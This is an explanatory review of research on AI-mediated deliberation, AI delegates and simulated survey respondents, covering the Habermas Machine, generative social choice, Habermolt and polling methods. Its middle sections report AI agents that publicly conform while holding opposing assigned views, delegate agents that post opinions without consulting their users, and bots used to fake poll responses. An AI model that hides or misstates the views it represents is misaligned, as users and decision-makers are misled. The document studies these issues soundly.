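Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. That is a modest lead over the 50% that no preference would give, but the machine took seconds while the human mediators took minutes. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that groups were less divided after using the machine. Its first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their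 size, but the revised ones gave minorities more weight than their share of the group.

When the team removed parts of the system in turn, they found that the simulated election, which uses the predicted votes, contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed. The model that predicts rankings was small and dated, but it outperformed a large general-purpose model because the researchers had trained it on participants' real rankings. That training could also make its predictions worse for people unlike those participants, and Tessler and colleagues warn that models may misinterpret text written in non-standard English or another language.

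A statement can also be popular without representing everyone accurately. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) argues that people need to be able to trace and challenge how a system represents their contributions, as well as vote on the result. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants see and correct the predicted rankings.

Larger groups would make this harder. To handle 1,000 people, the team proposes dividing them into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and merging these statements into ten and then into one. Participants could inspect the statements at every stage. But after the first stage, the machine would mediate between statements it had written, and someone whose view was left out of their table's statement would depend on others to raise it.

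### Predicting ratings for a whole population

A group doesn't have to agree on one statement. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, designed a method that produces several statements, each representing an equal share of the population. They tested it on abortion policy with 100 US residents and five statements, so each statement had to represent 20 people:

1. Participants answer open questions and rate five example statements from 0 ("very poorly" captures my view) to 6 ("exceptionally").
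2. A language model tries to write a statement that 20 of the participants would all rate highly. The score to maximize is the lowest rating among those 20.
3. The model predicts how every participant would rate the statement. The 20 with the highest predicted ratings now have their statement and leave the pool.
4. The method repeats steps 2 and 3 with the remaining 80 people, then 60, and so on until there are five statements.

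If the model wrote the best possible statements and predicted every rating correctly, the method would guarantee what Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. For example, if 20 people would all rate some other statement 5 or higher, the method couldn't leave all 20 with statements they rate below 5. The guarantee covers every possible statement, including ones nobody has thought of.

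Fish and colleagues checked the predictions by hiding one of the example ratings and asking GPT-4o to predict it from the person's other answers. The average error was 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6. Always guessing 3 would give an error of about 1.7 if ratings were spread evenly. GPT-4o also put 86.7% of pairs of different ratings in the right order. The figure was still 83.3% when both ratings were of the same statement by different people, so GPT-4o wasn't just recognizing which statements were popular.

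GPT-4o made these predictions from each participant's own account of their views, four of their ratings, and their reasons for those ratings. That is much more information than a demographic label, which may be why it did better than the personas in other studies, though the tasks were too different to compare directly.

For the final check, the researchers recruited another 100 US residents, whose views GPT-4o hadn't read, and assigned 20 to each of the five statements. Of these people, 84% said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". This is good evidence that the statements covered the range of opinion on abortion. It doesn't show that the method had placed each of the original participants correctly, because a set of five could include a suitable statement for someone even if the model had misread many of them.

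Real predictions are never perfect, so the original guarantee doesn't strictly apply in practice. In a follow-up also called *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) proved that a modified version of the method has a weaker guarantee, which declines gradually as prediction errors grow. Their version needs only free text about each person's opinions, not ratings. This makes it easier to use on existing material such as product reviews, but it removes the examples of how each person uses the rating scale.

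### Delegates that speak while their users are away

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name where AI agents take part in debates for their users. An agent interviews its user and saves notes on their views. At regular intervals it looks for open debates, joins those it judges it knows enough about, and writes an opinion without consulting the user. Agents also propose group statements and rank all the proposals, and the Schulze method picks the winner. The agents' rankings decide the result unless users change them, whereas in the Habermas Machine human participants vote on the statements they see.

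By May 2026, Habermolt had 159 agents, 140 debates and 2,404 opinions. Opinions that agents wrote only from notes about a user were more alike than those that followed an interview with the user on the topic. Their average similarity was 0.745, compared with 0.649 after an interview, where 1 means identical. Longer notes didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive. The comparison with interviews includes only 33 opinions that followed one, and people willing to sit through an interview may hold more distinctive views. Still, in one debate, 36 of 54 agents opened their opinion with the same words, which suggests that they relied on their model's usual way of discussing a topic.

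Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the contribution most likely to misrepresent them. But of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site's own system, only 8 had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or they may not have looked, so the lack of revisions is weak evidence that the agents represented them accurately. A correction also affects only future debates, so a user whose agent had misstated their view in ten earlier ones would have to find and fix each of those separately.

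Low and colleagues used two language models to judge whether the winning statements represented the participants. Each judge read an agent's notes and opinion, then chose between the site's winner and a statement that a model had written in one step. One judge chose the site's winner 62% of the time and the other 93%. The judges differed so much that it's unclear how well the statements represented even the agents, and the users themselves weren't asked.

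### Agents that keep their views to themselves

A delegate can know what its user thinks and still fail to say it. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) tested whether groups of AI agents show pluralistic ignorance, using eight models and 100 invented situations, such as a neighbourhood association planning to ban petrol-powered leaf blowers. In each group of 20 agents, the researcher assigned 16 a private belief against the policy and 4 a belief in favour, then had them discuss it.

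Between 64% and 94% of the dissenting agents conformed in public, depending on the model. But their prompts encouraged this, with an explanation of why most people seemed to support the policy and an instruction to try to fit in. Without those two parts, 52% to 92% still conformed, and the average across models fell from 85% to 72%.

Even the second set of figures doesn't show that agents hide their views without encouragement, because the prompts apparently still described who had endorsed the policy, and the situations were designed so that dissent would have negative social consequences. In the leaf blower case, the description included a warning that opponents could look hostile to the environment. The study also counted neutral statements as conforming, so an agent that said the timetable needed more discussion might have counted as hiding its opposition. But for one model, a check against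 human judgements found that the automatic scoring had understated conformity.

The agents then underestimated the opposition within their group. YS privately asked dissenting agents from three models how much of the group opposed the policy. The true figure was 80%, but the average estimates were 66% for GPT-4o-mini, 49% for GPT-4o and 42% for Kimi-K2.7. Estimates based only on the discussions would have been even lower. If 94% of Kimi's dissenters conformed, for example, only about 5% of the group openly objected. The agents' own assigned belief may have raised their estimates.

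An agent that spoke up rarely changed the discussion. Open opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in at most 26% of the situations for seven of the eight models, and in 48% for GPT-4o. Announcing that an anonymous poll had found 80% opposition produced a rise that large in only 25% of the situations for GPT-4o. YS concludes that simulations make norms look more stable than they are in human societies. But the study had no matching human groups, and the experiment in Riyadh suggests that people don't always respond strongly either.

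### Simulated participants who change their minds

Simulations can also replace the people in a deliberation. In 2019, America in One Room gave 526 registered voters the same survey before and after they read balanced briefings, discussed them in small groups, and questioned experts. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) gave language models these voters' demographic details and had the models answer the same questions before and after reading the briefings. The table shows the average change, on a scale from 0 to 10, across five questions about the other party, such as whether its supporters think clearly. A positive number means more hostility.

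| Participants | Change after policy briefings | Change after irrelevant articles |
|---|---|---|
| Real voters | −0.21 | |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | −0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | |

None of the five models' personas changed as the real voters did. GPT-5.1's became more hostile, three models' changed in the same direction as the voters but five to seven times as much, and DeepSeek's hardly changed. GPT-5.1's personas moved in the opposite direction from the voters on four of the five questions about the other party but on only 12 of the 47 policy questions, so a test based mainly on policy could have missed the problem.

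Wali and Tayyab argue that the models fall back on stereotypes of partisans instead of reasoning about the briefings. The last column only partly supports this explanation. When the researchers replaced the briefings with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, the personas in both models they tested became 0.75 points less hostile, more than three times the real voters' change. More than half of Gemini's response to the policy briefings could therefore be a response to reading any text. GPT-5.1's personas were 1.25 points more hostile with political content than with irrelevant content, which fits the stereotype explanation better.

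The real voters talked to each other, while the personas mostly only read, so the comparison isn't exact. When the researchers added other personas' opinions, GPT-5.1 moved in the wrong direction on one question instead of four, but Gemini's change grew to 18 times that of the voters. No single adjustment the researchers tried fixed both the direction and the size of the changes. A government that relied on GPT-5.1's personas in the original test would have concluded that deliberation makes partisans more hostile, when the voters who took part had become slightly less hostile.

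## What limit human misperception sets on value aggregation

If AI systems depend on second-hand estimates of people's values, they may seem unable to represent people any better than people represent each other. The argument has two premises:

1. People misjudge what other groups think.
2. AI systems learn what groups think from people.

It seems to follow that human accuracy sets a ceiling on how accurately AI systems can represent groups.

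### Where the ceiling holds

People misjudge other groups' views on most of the questions researchers have asked, though they describe their own friends and colleagues fairly well. An AI system that learns from people could pick up these errors if it learns from their guesses about other groups, but not if it learns from what they say about their own views. For example, Democrats guessed that 52% of Republicans thought controlled immigration could be good for America, while 85% of Republicans said so themselves.

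Human accuracy therefore isn't a general ceiling, and GPT-4 has already beaten people at estimating how US groups answered contentious survey questions.

The argument does hold when the training target is a guess. Suppose developers train a model to predict Democrats' guesses about Republicans, which average 52% with a standard deviation of 20 points. If training minimizes squared error, the best answer is 52%, with an expected squared error of 20², or 400. The true figure of 85% would have an expected squared error of 400 + 33², or 1,489, so training would move the model's answer away from it. Collecting more guesses would only make the model's estimate of the 52% average more precise.

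If a third of the training records were Republicans' own answers but were not labelled as such, the best prediction would be 63%. Labelling the records would let developers use only the Republicans' own answers.

A model trained only on people's guesses can be no more accurate than their average guess. It would still beat most guessers, because averaging cancels their individual errors and leaves only the error they share. In this example, the model would miss by 33 points and a typical Democrat by about 39.

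### The same error under different decision rules

Whether a wrong estimate leads to a wrong decision depends on how a system combines the groups' views. The table compares two rules for two groups of equal size. The first rule adopts a policy if most people support it, and the second requires at least 40% support in each group.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone | Majority rule | 40% in each group |
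|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True support, case 1 | 62% | 44% | 53% | Adopt | Adopt |
| Estimated support, case 1 | 76% | 30% | 53% | Adopt | Reject |
| True support, case 2 | 60% | 60% | 60% | Adopt | Adopt |
| Estimated support, case 2 | 45% | 45% | 45% | Reject | Adopt |

In case 1 the estimates exaggerate the gap between the groups. The two errors cancel out in the total, so majority rule gives the right result, but the other rule wrongly rejects the policy. In case 2 people underestimate support in both groups, as they do for climate action. These errors don't cancel out, so majority rule gives the wrong result.

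A rule that protects each group can fail even when the gap between groups is only modestly exaggerated. In case 1 the true gap is 18 points, and group B falls below 40% once the estimated gap exceeds 26 points, about 1.4 times the true gap. Americans who placed the two parties on policy scales exaggerated the gap by more than this, as did all six language models given the same task.

Majority rule is safe in case 1 only because the groups are the same size. If group A made up 40% of the population and group B 60%, true support would be 51.2% but estimated support would be 48.4%, so majority rule based on the estimates would reject the policy too.

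Underestimating the variety within a group can also change a decision, even if the average is exactly right. Suppose members of a group rate a policy from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (excellent):

| Rating | True share | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0% |
| 2 | 8% | 4% |
| 3 | 20% | 38% |
| 4 | 28% | 52% |
| 5 | 32% | 6% |

Both columns average 3.6, but the estimate has half the true standard deviation, which is roughly the error Americans make about their own parties. This error would not affect a rule that picks the policy with the highest average rating. But a rule that blocks any policy more than 10% of a group finds unacceptable would allow this one, because the estimate omits the 12% who object.

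Simulated respondents can make both kinds of error at once. Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that they tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and portray some answers as nearly universal.

### Who answers when researchers ask

Asking people directly avoids second-hand estimates, but few people take part. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes an August 2026 survey in which 5,166 of the 5,602 panel members invited replied, a response rate of 92%. The rate was 3% when it included everyone who had declined to join the panel or had since left it.

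The survey's 1.6-point margin of error covers only chance differences between samples. If 60% of the people willing to take part supported a policy and 55% of everyone else did, the survey would be almost 5 points too high. Weighting the answers by age, education and similar characteristics would help only if those characteristics explained the difference.

Small groups are a further problem for rules that require support in every group. With 100 respondents from a group, the margin of error is about 10 points, so a result of 44% couldn't establish whether the group had reached a 40% threshold.

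Online polls that anyone can join are cheaper but attract fake respondents. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) found that removing them generally improves the data, but that no single method does so reliably. Pew Research Center calculates that someone with five AI bots, each completing 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could make $30,000 a month. Pew's own panel resists this because people can't sign themselves up, and members take fewer than two surveys a month on average.

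### People who answer differently the second time

Many people give a different answer when they are asked the same question again. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) repeated a two-choice question later in the same survey, after other questions. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people switched answers. If everyone had answered at random, 50% would have. In a 1948 panel study that repeated questions about voting a month later, between 11% and 33% switched.

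Political scientists have long disagreed about what causes survey instability. Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people have no real opinion on major issues, and others blamed badly designed questions. Jenke and King reject both as the main explanation. They tested improved wordings of four questions, and none changed the instability significantly. They attribute much of the instability to randomness in how people think, including lapses of attention. *Is survey instability due to respondents who don't understand politics*, a summary of the same research, concludes that people have stable preferences but give error-prone answers.

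If that is right, the errors don't simply cancel out. Suppose everyone has a settled view but gives the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$, independently each time. The share who switch is

$$D = 2\varepsilon(1 - \varepsilon)$$

so a $D$ of 23% implies an $\varepsilon$ of about 13%. If true support is $p$, the survey will find

$$p(1 - \varepsilon) + (1 - p)\varepsilon$$

The groups at 62% and 44% would then appear to be at about 59% and 46%. Mistakes in people's own answers pull both groups towards 50% and make them look more alike, while outsiders' estimates usually push them apart. Majority rule would still give the right result for each group, but a group with 37% support would just pass the 40% threshold, and a minority of 5% would appear to be 17%.

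The calculation depends on people having settled views. Someone who is torn may support a policy on some days and oppose it on others, and neither answer is an error.

Preference training has the same problem, since a rater who sees the same two answers twice may choose differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes repeating comparisons in different ways to diagnose why. If the choice changes when the identical comparison is repeated later, the rater may have no real preference. If it changes when the wording changes, the rater may be forming a preference on the spot. If it changes when the two answers swap places, the rater may not be doing the task properly.

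### Using people's consistency as a yardstick

People don't always answer the same question the same way twice, so it would be unfair to expect a simulation to match every answer. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The participants also took surveys, including 150 scored questions from the General Social Survey, and repeated them two weeks later. In the study's current version, Claude Opus 5.5 predicts each person's answers from different amounts of information.

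| Prediction | Accuracy | Relative to people's own consistency | Progress from the most common answer to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

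Such results are usually presented as in the third column, and an earlier version of the study became known for a figure of 85%. But giving everyone the same answer already scores 75% on that measure, so the last column shows how much information about the person improves a simulation. Demographics add almost nothing, while the interview and surveys together close two-thirds of the gap.

People's own consistency isn't a strict upper limit either, because both of their answers can contain slips. With the 13% slip rate above, a person's two answers would agree 77% of the time, but someone who knew that person's settled view would match any one answer 87% of the time. Bang and colleagues point out that retests also count real changes of opinion as inconsistency, so they understate how reliable people are.

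In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) tested how much of what language models miss when simulating people's answers is noise. They subtracted the average answer to each question, leaving only how each person differed from that average. In one data set, participants had answered the same questions about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation in these differences was stable. Most of this stable variation was specific to particular questions, such as liking jazz more than most people do but coriander less. People's earlier answers recovered 58% of this question-specific part, and the language model recovered about 10%. Most of what the model missed was therefore real opinion rather than noise. In all four of the paper's data sets, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the model.

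A long record of someone's life helps predict their views mainly when it is relevant to the question. Park and colleagues' simulations did do better than giving everyone the same answer, perhaps because their interviews covered more relevant topics. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it for another four in ten. Ahn and colleagues also found that the model recovered far more of people's individual views on policy questions than on other questions.

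A system that only counts votes could tolerate predictions attached to the wrong people, because shuffling predictions between people leaves the totals unchanged. An AI delegate speaks for one person, so it needs accurate predictions for that person. Checking that simulated people are as varied as real ones would not reveal such mismatches. When researchers trained one model on participants' earlier answers, the spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but it recovered less than half as much of the stable, question-specific differences between people as it had before the training.

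### Answers nobody has

Some opinions are missing from both surveys and simulations. Someone who hides an unpopular view in public may also hide it from a researcher, and a simulation built on that person's answers will repeat the false ones. Anonymous methods help only if people trust that their answers can't be traced to them.

Simulations are most useful for questions that no survey has asked, but they are also hardest to check there because there are no real answers to compare them with. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns tested a simulation that came within about 2 points of a real poll on President Trump's approval and on voting for Congress, both of which pollsters ask about constantly. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by up to 12.8 points.

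New questions don't always cause large errors. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that put about 4.7% of respondents on the wrong answer for new questions, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Asking people directly also has a limit, since those who have never thought about an issue may make up an answer on the spot.

Some people can't answer surveys at all, such as those not yet born, young children and people with advanced dementia. Any system that takes their interests into account has to rely on someone else's estimate of those interests. The ceiling argument is strongest here, because there are no answers from them to learn from or to check the estimate against. By contrast, researchers could ask people in countries with few surveys if someone paid for it.

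### When correcting a belief changes the opinion

People's own answers can also depend on their mistakes about others. In the Riyadh experiment, men could say whether women should be allowed to work outside the home without guessing what their neighbours thought. But deciding whether to sign their wives up for a job service involved such a guess, and more men signed their wives up once they knew how many others supported women working. If a system had used only the men's answers to "Would you sign your wife up?", it would have recorded the misperception as part of their preferences.

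Correcting such a belief can change opinions more than once. If the link between perceived support and willingness in the 125-country climate survey were entirely causal, publishing the true level of willingness, 69%, would raise it to about 81%. Publishing each new figure would raise willingness again, until it settled at about 91%. If only a quarter of the link were causal, which is more plausible given how little corrections about climate beliefs have achieved, willingness would settle at 72%.

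Developers therefore have to decide whether to count the opinions people hold before they learn what others think or the ones they hold afterwards. They could at least measure the difference by asking people twice and showing them the first results in between.

Simulations are a poor substitute for the second round. Wali and Tayyab found that after reading balanced briefings, both the Democrats and the Republicans simulated by GPT-5.1 shifted in the opposite direction from real voters.

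### Simulating people or asking them

The main arguments for simulated input are cost, speed and reach. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, or about $63,000 for the whole sample, and could then ask the simulations any number of new questions. Shorter interviews may be enough, since removing 80% of the transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The European system needs no interviews and runs on a laptop. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* argues that simulated individuals could help researchers understand institutions and social networks, but that the methods aren't yet reliable.

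Park and colleagues recommend using simulations to explore questions and study designs before collecting human data, not to replace people. Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that sells such simulations, but only after they had designed the study and collected the data.

The main polling organizations support direct input. Claudia Deane of the Pew Research Center states its policy in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (2026): "Real people, not machines, answer our surveys." *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) describes Pew's own test, in which simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. NORC, which runs the General Social Survey, also supports direct input in *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents*.

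G. Elliott Morris, Benjamin Leff and Peter Enns have made the most detailed case for the limits of simulated survey samples, in reports for Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people. *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (2025) compared simulations with a survey of 1,500 Americans. One version using GPT-5 was off by 11.3 points on immigration opinion, although it was given each person's demographics, party, voting record and view of tariffs. The version that best predicted voting for Congress was the worst at predicting Trump's approval, so a developer couldn't safely choose a version by testing it on an election.

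The same researchers then tested simulated voters on results that no model could have memorized. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports forecasts for 14 races, made with a GPT-6 model five weeks before the vote. The simulations typically missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points and picked 9 winners, while averages of real polls from the same day missed by 6.4 points and picked 10. The polls' lead was modest and came from a small number of races. But the simulations also relied on real people's answers, because the researchers had adjusted the simulated population to match Pew's figures for party support.

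People who answer for themselves can also object to the question, change their minds or hold someone responsible for ignoring them. Predicting their votes accurately doesn't let them do any of these things, so better simulations wouldn't settle the whole dispute.

Some designs combine predicting people's answers with asking them directly. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), a simulation answered a person's survey questions when it was more than 75% confident and left the rest to the person. It answered 51% of the questions, with an average error of nearly one point on a seven-point scale. This saves effort, but a model can be confident because it relies on a stereotype, and then the people it misjudges are never asked.

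Another option is to put a new question to some of the people in a large panel and use their real answers to correct the simulations of the whole panel. This removes the simulations' average error, and the better they track individuals, the more precise the result. If $r$ is the correlation between simulated and real answers to the question, $n$ real answers are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1 - r^2}$$

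In the best of Ahn and colleagues' data sets, $r^2$ was about 0.11, so 1,000 answers would provide as much information as about 1,120. Park and colleagues' richest simulations had a correlation of 0.64 on questions with ordered answers, so 1,000 answers would provide as much information as roughly 1,700. The correction still depends on who joins the panel. Park and colleagues wanted people without a high school degree to make up 10.6% of their sample, but they made up 2.3%.
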